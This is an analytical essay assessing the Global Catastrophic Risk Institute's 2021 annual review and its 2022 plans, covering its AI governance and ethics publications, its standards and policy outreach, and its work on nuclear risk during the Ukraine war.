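# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's 2021 annual review and its plans for 2022

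## The institute and its year-end review

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small nonprofit think tank that works on global catastrophic risk, the risk of events that could seriously harm or destroy human civilization worldwide. Examples include nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid collisions and runaway artificial intelligence (AI). At the end of each year, GCRI publishes an account of its recent work and its plans. In the 2021 account, executive director Seth Baum wrote that GCRI had broadly done what it had planned to do that year, and that this gave some reason to expect it would carry out its plans for 2022. Baum was also asking readers for money, so his argument is worth checking, and enough of GCRI's record is public to do so.

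### Origins and structure

Baum and Tony Barrett founded GCRI in 2011. According to GCRI's website, they met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the leading professional society for people who study risk. Risk analysts typically break a possible disaster into the steps that could lead to it, then estimate how likely each step is and how much harm would follow. The founders applied this method to a wide range of dangers. In 2013, they and a colleague published a model of how the United States or Russia might mistake a false alarm for a real attack and start a nuclear war. In 2015, Baum and other co-authors wrote about refuges for survivors and about how to feed people after a catastrophe had ruined agriculture.

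GCRI's early funding was modest. *Curriculum Vitae* (Baum, 2025) lists selected grants from those years, which include a donation of $8,400 in 2011–2012 and four grants from the US Department of Homeland Security between 2013 and 2016. Those four grants totaled $185,000, most of it for studying emerging technologies that might cause catastrophes. Later grants were larger and covered a narrower subject. The Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation gave GCRI $250,000 in 2018 and again in 2019, each time for a year of AI projects.

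GCRI's founders designed it for remote collaboration, which Baum later credited for its easy adjustment to the COVID-19 pandemic. GCRI operates as a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a fiscal sponsor, which is an established charity that receives donations on behalf of smaller projects. GCRI is not a separate charity, but donors can deduct their gifts from US taxes because the sponsor is tax-exempt.

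Baum divides the work into four areas: research, outreach, community support and organization development. Asked in December 2021 to name the three biggest problems holding GCRI back, he explained why it works in these areas. Nobody knows the best ways to reduce global catastrophic risk, so GCRI does research. It cannot take all of the necessary actions on its own, so it does outreach to people who are well placed to act and supports the wider community working on the risks. It works on organization development because it lacks the capacity to do as much of this as it would like. The areas also help one another. Researchers learn which questions are worth answering by talking to decision-makers, and some of the newcomers GCRI advises become co-authors.

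Baum conceded that this was "perhaps a bit vague", and it is. But it makes clear that almost everything GCRI does can lower a risk only through other people, such as an official who reads a paper or a student who goes on to a career in the field. Finding out what became of the papers and advisees is much harder than counting them, and an annual review written weeks after the events can hardly attempt it.

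### A report and an appeal

GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) first appeared under a clumsier but more accurate title, "Summary of 2021-2022 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising". After a short opening, Baum reviews the year's accomplishments in the four areas, then the plans for 2022 in the same areas, and closes with a request for funds. Each of the year's nine publications gets its own paragraph, but the research plans for 2022 take up only three sentences.

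The review is cheerful, calling 2021 "a good year for GCRI" in its first sentence. It reports higher productivity and describes the advising programme (an open call, held every year since 2019, for anyone who wants to work on global catastrophic risk) as "a great success". Baum acknowledged some difficulties, namely the pandemic and the coming departure of Robert de Neufville, the director of communications, who had been involved since 2013. He also said that GCRI had not settled the hard question of whether and how to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) with policymakers. AGI is AI able to perform across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and the worry is that talk of it might prompt some governments or companies to build it carelessly. The review doesn't list projects that GCRI dropped or grants that it sought and failed to get, though Baum did remark that the details of the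 year's work had varied with, among other things, which projects won funding.

Baum closes the review by citing GCRI's accomplishments as a reason to donate. He says that increased funding over the past year let GCRI hire a researcher, Andrea Owe, whose work had already produced three publications and three talks, and that more funding would allow more such work. He named no fundraising target, but he had been bolder a few years earlier, when *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 updates* described GCRI as possibly "at a turning point" and sought $1.5 million, enough to pay a leadership team of three for three years with a little left for expansion.

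Baum ran the organization, judged its year and asked for the money. This is normal for a small charity and is no reason to think the facts are wrong. Most of them are easy to verify, such as whether a journal article exists. Bias is more likely in what Baum chose to include and in the adjectives he used.

Although GCRI's stated purpose is to look across all the risks, its 2021 review is overwhelmingly about AI. All nine publications concern AI, as do five of the eight talks and both of the standards projects in which GCRI people took part. Nuclear weapons come up twice, as a subject on which GCRI would "possibly" do some outreach in 2022 and in a list of de Neufville's past work, which included a model of the probability of nuclear war. Pandemics appear only as a condition under which GCRI worked. Climate change, the subject of Baum's doctorate, has no project of its own, though several of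 the AI papers deal with the environment. Baum's curriculum vitae dates an article on asteroid defence to January 2021, but it is not among the nine publications, perhaps because GCRI had counted it the year before.

Baum said the institute's research had concentrated on AI "thanks to funding from Gordon Irlam". If funders largely decide what the institute studies, its research plans for 2022 are partly a forecast of what funders will pay for.

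### The claim about plans

Baum's central claim was that GCRI's work in 2021 was "broadly consistent" with the plans it had published a year before. He later wrote that it was consistent "to a large extent", though the details had varied with ordinary changes in circumstances. He concluded that this consistency demonstrated GCRI's ability to plan and carry out work, and that it gave "some confidence" that GCRI would follow its 2022 plans too.

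Testing the first part means comparing the plans GCRI published in 2020 with its record for 2021, item by item. GCRI will have completed some items, changed or dropped others, and done some things that were not in any plan. Baum mentioned one such addition, a fellowship programme to honour outside collaborators, which he called a "late addition". The dropped items matter most for the test, but a reader is least likely to find them in the 2021 review because Baum arranged it around what GCRI had done.

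A plan also has to be definite enough to fail, and GCRI's plans for 2022 vary in this respect. It would be easy to check whether GCRI held another round of the advising programme, as planned. But GCRI also said it was "likely to also pursue additional research projects as opportunities arise", and it is hard to imagine a year that would contradict this. Baum added that the whole plan left room to adjust to funding and new opportunities. That flexibility is sensible for an organization that does not know its income, but it makes keeping to the plan less meaningful.

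Journals date their articles, standards bodies publish drafts, and funders often announce their grants, so outsiders can check this work without relying on GCRI. Baum also reported many private conversations in 2021, on political partisanship among other topics, and a series of interviews about AGI and policy. These may well have been useful, but outsiders have little to inspect.

The inference that GCRI would carry out its 2022 plans is weaker than the claim that it carried out its 2021 plans. One year's success is evidence about the next only so far as the conditions behind it, chiefly staff and funding, stay in place. Baum's review indicated that neither was settled: a long-serving colleague was leaving, another was becoming deputy director, and hiring would depend on fundraising. The 2022 plans can be compared with what GCRI reported a year later. If GCRI followed its plans in both years,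 that would establish that it is reliable, which is all Baum claimed, but not that its work made a catastrophe less likely, since an organization can fully carry out a useless plan.

### First readers

Some early readers probably found the review through the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Baum invited questions there on 13 December 2021 and spent the day answering them on 17 December. He linked to the review for more detail on GCRI's work.

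Most of the questions were about the risks themselves. One reader asked for a comparison of AI, nuclear weapons, asteroids, climate change and biosecurity in half a dozen ways, beginning with where fewer than ten people could have the most effect. Baum, the institute's head, chose nuclear weapons, because the US president alone can order a launch. He put climate change last, because cutting emissions takes action by huge numbers of people. He had set aside the size of the risks, and his example was a president, who has different opportunities from a think tank, so his answer does not necessarily conflict with the institute's having just reported a year without new nuclear research.

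He also gave a better reason for concentrating on AI than the one in the review. Governments were then writing their first serious AI policies, and policies may stay in place for a long time once set, so the chance to influence them would not last. He thought researchers concerned with long-term catastrophe had neglected how companies govern their AI work. When asked which research topics were the most neglected, he gave a list and admitted that it closely matched his own research agenda, "which may be a bit of a bias".

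The sharpest challenge in the comment thread concerned AI ethics, a large part of GCRI's output that year. A questioner doubted that the work was worth doing yet, arguing that people would make better decisions about how to use powerful AI once they had it, and that those later decisions would matter more. Baum replied that by then it could be too late. He argued that even if humanity gets a long period to reflect, the outcome may depend on conditions at the start, and that ethics already matters for the weaker AI used in military and environmental affairs. The disagreement depends on whether there will be a safe interval between building powerful AI and having to decide what it is for.

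That month, an outside donor also posted on the same forum a long comparison of organizations working on AI risk, the latest in a yearly series that began in 2016. The method borrows from how securities analysts assess companies. The donor read what each organization had produced between 1 December 2020 and 30 November 2021 and judged it against the organization's budget to get a rough sense of value for money. The donor also divided each organization's cash and promised grants by its budget for the next year. The result is the organization's runway, the time it can operate on the money it has, which indicates how urgently it needs more.

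The method suits GCRI poorly in some ways. The donor assessed AI work and, by the donor's own account, treated everything else "only very cursorily". In most years that would leave out much of what GCRI does, though in 2021 it left out rather little. The donor also credited each paper to its first author's organization, so only five of GCRI's nine publications appeared under its name, along with a public statement on the attack on the US Capitol that January. The comments on them are short and mostly descriptive. The donor called several papers from other organizations excellent, but none of GCRI's. However, the donor admitted to a general policy of not singling out weak work, so it would be rash to infer much from a neutral comment.

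The donor also told readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organization in the comparison, having accumulated too many that year to disclose individually. GCRI, like most of the others, had seen a draft of its own entry. The comparison is still useful as a second set of figures and as a reading of the papers by someone outside GCRI, but it carries little weight as a judgment of their quality. The donor's gift that year went to a fund that supports individual researchers.

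### GCRI since 2021

GCRI did not grow as Baum had hoped. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2024), the core team peaked at five people in 2021–2022, and by the end of 2024 only Baum remained. Barrett had just left for a post at the US Department of Homeland Security but stayed on as a senior advisor to GCRI. Baum wrote that GCRI had considered disbanding. He attributed part of the trouble to the field's preference for work on single risks over work across them, but took "full responsibility" for how small GCRI had remained. The report is much less cheerful than the 2021 review and more informative. GCRI has since moved to a new website and is retiring the old one, where it published the 2021 review.

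Baum was still executive director in the summer of 2026, and the range of subjects had widened again. Baum (2026) lists recent work including commentaries on AI risk, an article on Ukraine and nuclear war, a symposium on world peace, and an August 2026 report, written with four colleagues, on how militaries affect global catastrophic risk. The advising programme has also continued, and Baum says in *Bio* that it has supported more than 300 people over seven years.

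Baum's largest project is now a series of articles on democracy in the United States, and it has led him to doubt some of his earlier practice. He wrote in July 2026 that experts like himself had mostly given politically neutral advice directly to government officials. He now thinks this excluded ordinary citizens from policymaking and left nobody organized to push back when officials went wrong. He thinks experts should help citizens organize instead.

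## Nine publications, all on AI

Six of the nine publications in the 2021 review appeared in academic journals, five as full articles and one as a short comment. The other three are a technical report, a conference paper and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to Baum's own list of academic publications, where he marks unreviewed items, the journal pieces and the conference paper were peer reviewed, but the technical report was not.

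Baum co-wrote all nine publications, including one article with fourteen other authors. The year before, he had written five of GCRI's seven publications alone. Because outside co-authors did more of the work in 2021, the increase from seven publications to nine doesn't show much about whether GCRI itself had become more productive.

Gordon Irlam's foundation funded the technical report, among other AI projects, and Irlam commented on a draft. The report is dated 2020, but GCRI first counted it in the 2021 review.

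### Counting the AGI projects

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum 2020), the technical report, is a census of projects that aim to build AGI. It updates the first attempt at one, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum 2017). The count matters because earlier research suggested that the danger grows with the number of rival projects, as they become less likely to cooperate on safety. Anyone drafting a treaty on AGI would also need to know which countries to include.

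From June to September 2020, the team searched the web, the research literature, a database of companies and a site where programmers share code. It also followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. For each project, it recorded the type of institution, country, size, stated goals, military connections, whether the code was public, and how much the project engaged with safety. A project counted as active if it had shown any activity in the previous three years, so one that disbanded in 2019 still counted as active in 2020.

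The team found 72 active projects in 37 countries. Baum had found 45 in 2017, but almost all of the increase came from better searching. When the team applied its wider search to 2017, it found that 70 projects had been active then. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020, along with 15 new ones.

Even the corrected comparison is rough. The team could not search the databases as they stood in 2017, so it may have missed projects that had since vanished. On the other hand, some projects that were secret in 2017 had gone public by 2020, but the team could not find those that were still secret.

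Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the field had changed little in three years, apart from small shifts such as a rise in corporate projects and a fall in academic ones. In its 2021 review, however, GCRI reported more projects and "a shift in trends" toward smaller, more corporate and more humanitarian ones, and left out the recount. The review's wording is accurate as a comparison of two surveys, but most readers would think it meant the field itself had changed.

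About half of the 72 projects were in private corporations, and almost half were based in the United States. Only nine had visible military connections, mostly for basic research. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne. The largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. More than half of the projects stated humanitarian goals, but most did nothing visible about safety.

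These findings rely on what the projects chose to publish, and the team searched mainly in English. Few companies named profit as a goal, though many presumably want it, and a secret military project would not appear at all. The team therefore treated its count of 72 as a minimum. It also left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many to examine individually, and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. In hindsight, this exclusion looks like the survey's most serious gap, because large language models came out of deep learning and a company can make substantial progress toward general AI without declaring it as a goal.

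The outside donor who compared AI organizations that December called the survey basically a massive list and fairly subjective in places, but knew of nothing else like it since the 2017 version. The donor didn't comment more favorably on any of GCRI's other papers that year.

### One success or everyone's effort

If dozens of projects are under way, the outcome depends on how they affect one another. *Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) defines collective action as the actions of two or more agents that combine to achieve a result. The article introduces the social science of collective action and reviews earlier writing on the subject in connection with AI.

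Some cases of collective action are fairly easy because everyone's interests align. If AI developers would all gain from a common technical platform, they only have to agree on one. A race between developers can be much harder. Suppose two companies can each work carefully or hurriedly. Each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, because it gets ahead of a careful rival or keeps up with a hasty one. Both therefore hurry, though each would have preferred that both take care. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of self-interest leading a group to a bad result. De Neufville (2021), in a summary of *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that a race might also bring useful AI sooner. It becomes dangerous when the desire to win conflicts with making the technology safe.

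It also matters whether a problem needs one successful effort or a contribution from everyone, as Baum illustrated in his answers on the forum. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, one mission that deflects it saves everybody, so the outcome depends on the best single effort rather than the combined total. Climate change depends on total emissions, so a country that stops emitting removes only its own share.

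This affects how to address the problem. With the asteroid, it makes sense to concentrate money and talent on the most capable program, and most countries can stay out with little harm. With the climate, every country that leaves the work to others makes the result worse. Each is tempted to do so because it benefits from other countries' emissions cuts whether or not it makes any itself.

Baum thought that one research group might invent an AI safety technique that others would readily adopt, but that adoption could instead be the bottleneck, and would take many more people. One effort can also be enough to cause a disaster, as when a single laboratory releases a dangerous pathogen.

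De Neufville and Baum considered government regulation, private markets and self-organization by the people involved. They concluded that none of these alone would solve every problem and favored a mix. This is sensible but not very specific, and de Neufville acknowledged that much work remained on how to govern particular cases. The donor remarked only that the ideas applied to both near-term AI and AGI.

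### How to influence a company

The survey had found that corporations ran about half of the AGI projects, so it was natural for GCRI to ask who can influence a corporation. Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) discussed nine kinds of actor who can in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*. They used "corporate governance" broadly, for all the ways people inside and outside a company affect how it develops and uses AI.

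Managers have the most direct control. They set policies, create review processes and can tie pay to good conduct. Workers make many design decisions, and skilled AI researchers were scarce enough that management had reason to listen when they protested. Investors can propose resolutions or try to replace the board, but their power is often limited. The founders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, for example, held most of the votes without owning most of the shares.

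Outside the company, business partners can attach conditions to contracts, and competitors can set an example. Industry consortia can turn good practice into standards, which courts and regulators may later rely on. Nonprofits do research and run campaigns, journalists publish what insiders leak, and members of the public can switch products or vote. Governments write binding rules and buy AI products.

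One of the paper's main cases is the sale of facial recognition software to the police. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union, a nonprofit, campaigned against Amazon's sales to governments, drawing on research that had found bias in such software. Hundreds of Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling it to law enforcement, but management kept selling it. In 2019, shareholders proposed a ban on sales to government agencies, and in 2020 they proposed an independent study of the risks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped Amazon's attempt to block a vote, but both resolutions failed.

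Later in 2020, after Minneapolis police killed George Floyd, there were widespread protests against racism and police brutality. IBM announced that it would no longer sell facial recognition to law enforcement. Amazon and then Microsoft soon did the same, and Microsoft's president referred to the other two companies' decisions.

Cihon and colleagues suggested that the earlier campaign may have laid the groundwork for Amazon's change of policy. That is possible, but the events also fit a simpler explanation, that the protests caused nearly all of the change. The paper's other examples don't settle which methods are reliable. Google left Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project to classify drone video, after a leak to the press and a letter signed by more than 3,000 employees. In the same year, Microsoft employees published a letter against their company's bid for a defense computing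 contract, but Microsoft went ahead with the bid. GCRI conceded, on its page about *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), that the paper does not evaluate how effective each option is, which makes it less useful to anyone deciding where to put their effort.

The paper also wrongly credits corporate researchers in the United States with publishing over 50% more AI papers than academics in 2018, when academics published substantially more. GCRI posted a correction in October 2021. Baum called the paper a blueprint in the annual review later that year but did not mention the error. The mistake does not undermine the paper's argument, since companies' influence on AI does not depend on how many papers they publish, but the review would have been a good place to repeat the correction.

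In the forum post, Baum and Schuett extended the argument to AGI. They wrote that corporations were leading its development, and made the complaint about neglect that Baum repeated in his December answers. They also wrote a related article with two colleagues on AI certification, which addresses the problem that outsiders usually can't inspect an AI system or its developer. A certificate shows that someone has checked the system or developer against a standard. The article identified seven certification programs, some active and some only proposed.

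### Whose interests count

The remaining four publications concern ethics and the environment. The most ambitious is an article by Andrea Owe and Baum on nonhumans in AI ethics, including animals, nature and perhaps artificial agents. They found that few existing statements of AI principles explicitly mention animals. As examples of this human-centered thinking, GCRI cites the phrases "AI for people" and "human-compatible AI".

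Owe and Baum argued that nonhumans deserve moral consideration, that AI ethics has mostly neglected them, and that this neglect could be catastrophic if designers carry it over into an advanced AGI. A system powerful enough to reshape the world would affect far more than people. As the donor noted in an otherwise neutral summary, the argument only requires giving animals some weight, not valuing them as highly as humans.

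An AI that faithfully served people would protect animals, because many people care about them, but only as much as people wanted it to. The treatment of farm animals suggests that this might not be much. Readers who think that only human interests matter in themselves will reject the argument at its first step, and a survey of AI principles can't change their minds.

The article also makes the forum dispute over AI ethics more concrete. Even if the questioner was right that people will decide better later, waiting is safe only if the first powerful systems leave the moral questions open. If developers have already built a system to serve only human preferences, it may be hard to add animals' interests later. Baum considered a long period of reflection only one part of the range of possible futures. The case for doing this work early depends heavily on how large that part is, which he did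 not estimate.

The other three publications are narrower. In the short comment, Baum and Owe asked environmental ethicists to contribute to debates about AI, for instance on its energy use and on the moral status of artificial life. In the conference paper, they distinguished sustaining something (keeping it going) from optimizing it (making it as good as possible), and preferred optimizing where the two conflict. Owe presented the paper at the AI for People conference, although "AI for people" was one of the phrases she and Baum wanted to replace.

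Victor Galaz of the Stockholm Resilience Centre led the fifteen-author article, which examines AI in fields such as farming. Software that uses sensor data to manage water and fertilizer can help the environment. But its training data may not match local conditions, and a cyberattack could disrupt many farms at once.

### The research plan and the record

GCRI (2020) had planned to do substantial work on AI in 2021, "especially questions of ethics and governance", and it did. In the same plan, it expected to do more work on risk and decision analysis, which uses estimates of risk to choose between actions. It also expected to keep comparing risks, including cases where reducing one risk affects another. For example, a nuclear explosive might deflect an asteroid, but preparing to use one could affect the risk of nuclear war.

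None of the nine publications is mainly about either of the two research areas GCRI had named, and GCRI does not mention this in its 2021 review. Baum did give a seminar on risk analysis and AGI in February 2021, and unpublished work may have been in progress. GCRI had also warned in its plan that the details depended on funding, and Irlam's money was for AI.

The table below sorts the publications in three successive annual reports by their main subject.

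| Report | Publications | Mainly about AI | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 3 | Asteroids and conflict, estimating the probability of catastrophe, pandemic preparedness |
| 2021 | 9 | 9 | None |
| 2022 | 9 | 0 | Natural hazards, pandemic refuges, nuclear war, climate change, space, the value of nonhumans, a book on existential risk |

The 2022 figures are surprising because GCRI wrote in its *2022 Annual Report* that its research had "focused heavily on AI risk and related ethics issues". The closest of the nine to AI is an article by Owe, Baum and Mark Coeckelbergh on whether nonhumans have value in themselves, which discusses technology alongside ecosystems and works of art. The most likely explanation is delay, since research often appears a year or more after the work begins, and GCRI said that AI projects funded by Irlam in late 2021 were still active. Russia's invasion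 of Ukraine, which GCRI could not have planned for, also prompted Baum to write about nuclear war.

Because of publication delays, the papers GCRI publishes in a given year are a poor guide to what it worked on that year. The delays may partly excuse the lack of risk analysis in 2021, since some of that work appeared in 2022. One article examined six natural risks and argued that earlier theoretical research had understated them, and another discussed how to quantify the risk of nuclear war. Over the two years, GCRI followed its 2020 plan fairly well.

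The research plan for 2022 was looser. GCRI intended to continue Irlam's AI projects, Owe's ethics research and various projects with outside collaborators. The ethics research and the collaborations led to publications that year, but none on the list clearly came from the AI projects.

Apart from the environmental ethics comment, which reached a journal issue only in 2023, Baum lists only three academic publications on AI from after 2022. One is another comment with Owe, "From AI for people to AI for the world and the universe". It continues a theme that Baum also covered in "Nonhuman-compatible AI", a seminar he gave at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in February 2022. The second concerns the manipulation of society's values to bias an AI system designed to follow them.

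The third is "Assessing the risk of takeover catastrophe from large language models", published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. It applies the risk analysis that GCRI had promised for 2021 to AI, the subject GCRI worked on instead that year. Baum's list, up to May 2025, contains no third survey of AGI projects and nothing further on corporate governance.

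## Outreach to standards bodies, government and the public

At the end of 2020, GCRI planned to continue its outreach to policymakers in 2021. In 2020 this work had included the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards. GCRI also hoped to turn public alarm about COVID-19 into support for reducing other catastrophic risks. The policy work went ahead, but the pandemic plan seems to have lapsed, since neither the outreach projects in the 2021 review nor the titles of the eight talks concern COVID-19, and Baum did not say why.

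### The NIST framework

The largest policy project concerned the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress ordered the framework in a law that took effect on January 1, 2021. NIST describes it as a voluntary resource for organizations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The framework has four functions: govern (decide who is responsible for what), map (identify the setting in which a system will operate and the harm it could do there), measure (assess the risks) and manage (choose which risks to reduce and how).

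Tony Barrett, GCRI's director of research, used money from Irlam to begin outreach to NIST at the start of 2021. This went well enough to bring him further funding, and he continued the work in posts at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on threats to humanity's survival. He wanted the framework to deal properly with catastrophic risks, which a company checking an ordinary product might never consider.

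*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, June 2022) recommended that organizations consider a system's unintended uses and misuse as well as its intended use. It also recommended that they assess factors that could contribute to a catastrophe and report their findings. For later versions, the group wanted NIST to add guidance on general-purpose AI, which people can put to many different uses.

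NIST published version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023, and its chapter on framing risk has one strong passage on catastrophic risk. It advises organizations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks well enough. But the advice is voluntary, and each organization judges for itself whether a catastrophic risk is present. A company is unlikely to find such a risk without looking for it, so the recommendations on assessment mattered at least as much. The Berkeley group revised its own guidance in February, and in November it published a first version of the extra guidance on general-purpose AI.

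GCRI can take credit for starting this work but probably not for much of the result. The 2022 guidance lists Berkeley as the affiliation of all four co-authors. Baum thanked Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, for an "instrumental role", and by 2022 GCRI described itself only as supporting an effort by several organizations. According to NIST's web page on the project, *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organizations contributed over 18 months. NIST has put their comments online, so a reader could compare Barrett's requests with the final text. Even a close match wouldn't prove his influence, because others may have asked for the same things.

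An 18-month development period would mean NIST's process started in mid-2021, about half a year after Barrett began. Other funders then chose to support his project, which is better evidence of its quality than GCRI calling it "successful".

The text of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) may change. A revised version is in progress, according to the web edition. In July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That list does not include catastrophic risk, although climate change is one of the catastrophes GCRI studies.

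### Six years on an IEEE standard

Baum and Andrea Owe belonged to the expert working group for IEEE P2863, a recommended practice on how organizations should govern AI. They had a more direct part in the drafting than Barrett had at NIST, which wrote its text after hearing from outsiders. They wanted the standard to address catastrophic risks and nonhumans, and in 2022 GCRI added environmental issues to these aims. Through the working group, they could bring the argument of their ethics papers into a document that companies might use.

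GCRI said in its plans for 2022 that it would stay with both the NIST and IEEE projects "to the end". The IEEE project was authorized in February 2020, and the board approved the finished standard on 4 June 2026 (IEEE, 2026). Owe left GCRI at the end of 2022, before the standard was approved.

The standard sets out principles for an organization's governing body and processes for putting them into practice. Case studies show how to apply the processes, including when two principles conflict. A retailer's listing, mystandards.biz's *Standard IEEE P2863 2.9.2026 preview* (2026), gives the standard's length as 77 pages. The listing's many keywords include "stewardship and environmental sustainability", safety, controllability and red teaming (attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses), but not catastrophic risk or nonhumans.

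The keywords suggest that GCRI's two most distinctive concerns did not become main themes, though this is weak evidence, since a discussion of catastrophes could easily come under safety. The environmental keyword is closer to what Baum and Owe wanted, but many others would have wanted it too. GCRI described their work in both 2021 and 2022 as "oriented toward encouraging" attention to these subjects, and did not name any change the two had made to the draft.

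### Staying out of party politics

Baum also reported on two obstacles to outreach, the first of which is political partisanship. Parties disagree about matters that affect catastrophic risk, so an honest analyst may sometimes have to say that one party's policy is more dangerous. But officials often expect outside analysts to be nonpartisan, and advisers who take sides may lose their audience when another party takes power. GCRI calls itself a nonpartisan think tank.

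After a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 to stop Congress from certifying the presidential election, GCRI published a statement saying it was "appalled and disgusted". It blamed right-wing domestic violent extremists and cited research that such extremism had been the main source of terrorism in the United States since September 2001. It also opposed political violence of every kind.

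GCRI's *January Newsletter* (2021) gave two reasons why a riot was relevant to its work on global catastrophe. Some extremists dream of a worldwide genocide of non-white people, and the systems of disinformation behind the attack also undermine the governance of climate change and COVID-19.

The outside donor thought the genocide link "a bit of a stretch". That seems right, because many unlikely things would have to happen between a riot in Washington and a global genocide, and risk analysts would normally spell them out. The link through disinformation is more convincing, because people who reject official sources about an election may well reject them about a vaccine. The donor also called the event a "protest", where GCRI had written "insurrection", and even that choice of word can look like taking sides.

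GCRI concluded from its private conversations on the problem that nonpartisanship remains important, that people can discuss partisan subjects thoughtfully and respectfully, and that concern about catastrophe is compatible with a wide range of political views. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the hard question of what to do when one party's conduct is a large part of the risk. The Capitol statement at least suggests a working rule of condemning violence and naming those responsible without endorsing a party.

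### Whether to tell governments about AGI

The second problem, whether to discuss AGI with officials, was the only one GCRI had not settled. Officials can't reduce a danger they don't know about, but they may not respond to a warning as intended. A defense ministry that learns how powerful AGI could be might decide to build it first and worry about safety later. Governments both regulate and develop AI, so the same briefing could prompt them to do either.

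GCRI's survey partly supports this worry. Few of the AGI projects had visible military connections, so in 2020 most governments did not appear to be racing to build AGI, and a clumsy warning might have changed that. But silence helps only if officials would not soon hear about AGI from someone else. If they would, an adviser who keeps quiet loses the chance to put safety first in the conversation.

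GCRI found from its interviews that the answer depended partly on people's expectations of AGI and partly on their beliefs about how governments generally behave. For instance, someone who thinks AGI is decades away loses little by waiting, while someone who expects it soon may see an urgent need to act. People will also be readier to speak if they think governments usually regulate new technologies rather than compete for them. Interviews can reveal these differences but can't settle them, and GCRI had produced nothing on the question that it was ready to publish.

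GCRI doubted that it was wise to raise AGI directly with officials, and it's to Baum's credit that he said so in a document asking for money. GCRI was plainly not trying to keep the subject secret, since it had already published a list of AGI projects in a report with "policy" in its title. Barrett's work at NIST suggests a partial way around the difficulty, because one can ask for rules on catastrophic risk without predicting that anyone will build AGI.

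GCRI expected "a renewed effort" on the question in 2022, but its report for that year doesn't mention one. The report comes closest when it refers to outside collaborators whose work included mapping AGI scenarios. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within months the heads of AI companies were discussing AGI with governments in public, so there was little left to decide about whether to raise the subject at all.

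### The rest of the 2022 plan

The one new direction GCRI had in mind for 2022 was outreach on AI corporate governance. Its article on the subject had suggested several ideas that GCRI was "keen to pursue". At the end of the year it reported no such outreach, and none of the 13 talks it listed has corporate governance in its title. The IEEE standard concerns how organizations govern AI, so work on it could count, but GCRI had joined that project earlier and listed it separately in the plan.

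GCRI did respond to one request for comments that the plan had not mentioned. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was updating the national strategy for AI research and development, and GCRI submitted comments on 4 March, according to its *March Newsletter* (2022).

The plan had also called for outreach on international security, "including AI and possibly also nuclear weapons". The AI outreach began modestly. GCRI's *December Newsletter* (2021) mentions a poster on military AI that Baum and GCRI fellow Uliana Certan had just presented to the Society for Risk Analysis. Nuclear weapons were a lower priority until Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

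### Ukraine and the risk of nuclear war

GCRI responded quickly to the Russian invasion of Ukraine. On 3 March, *GCRI statement on the Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Baum, Barrett and Fitzgerald, 2022) condemned the Russian government's actions. Baum's BBC Future article, "How to evaluate the risk of nuclear war", explained how analysts try to quantify that risk, both in general and during the invasion, and Vox quoted the article. GCRI also published a series of analyses on social media and discussed them with journalists.

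Three weeks into the war, Baum (2022) explained in *Early reflections and resources on the Russian invasion of Ukraine* why the risk of nuclear war is so hard to estimate. Much of the relevant information is secret, and the only nuclear war so far was in 1945, in circumstances that no longer exist. During a crisis, an estimate can also go out of date in a day. Baum gave the example of Robert de Neufville, by then a former colleague, who has a strong forecasting record. In mid-February, de Neufville cut his estimate of the chance that Russia would attack from 65% to 25% within about three days, because tensions seemed to be easing. Russia attacked less than two weeks later. Baum used the example to show how fast events can change, and did not think it made de Neufville a bad forecaster.

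The outcome of the war would not show how large the risk had been. If the war ended without coming close to a nuclear exchange, that could mean that nuclear war is very unlikely even in an extreme crisis, or that people had worked hard to prevent one and should keep doing so.

Baum was cautious about his own role. More than once he looked into an idea and found that it was bad or that better-qualified people had already acted on it. He settled on two topics. The first was the danger that a military might mistake an asteroid explosion or the effects of a solar storm for an attack, an obscure subject he happened to know. His correspondence about asteroids persuaded him that this part of the risk was even lower than he had thought. The second was how strongly NATO should support Ukraine without provoking a wider war, which he called arguably the alliance's most important decision about the war.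 He gave no details of his work on this second topic.

Baum's public argument for estimating nuclear risk drew criticism that autumn. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, had argued that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency, so assigning a probability to one is meaningless. Baum replied that this only ruled out estimates based on counting past cases. A Bayesian analyst can start from a subjective probability and revise it as evidence comes in, even for events that have hardly ever happened.

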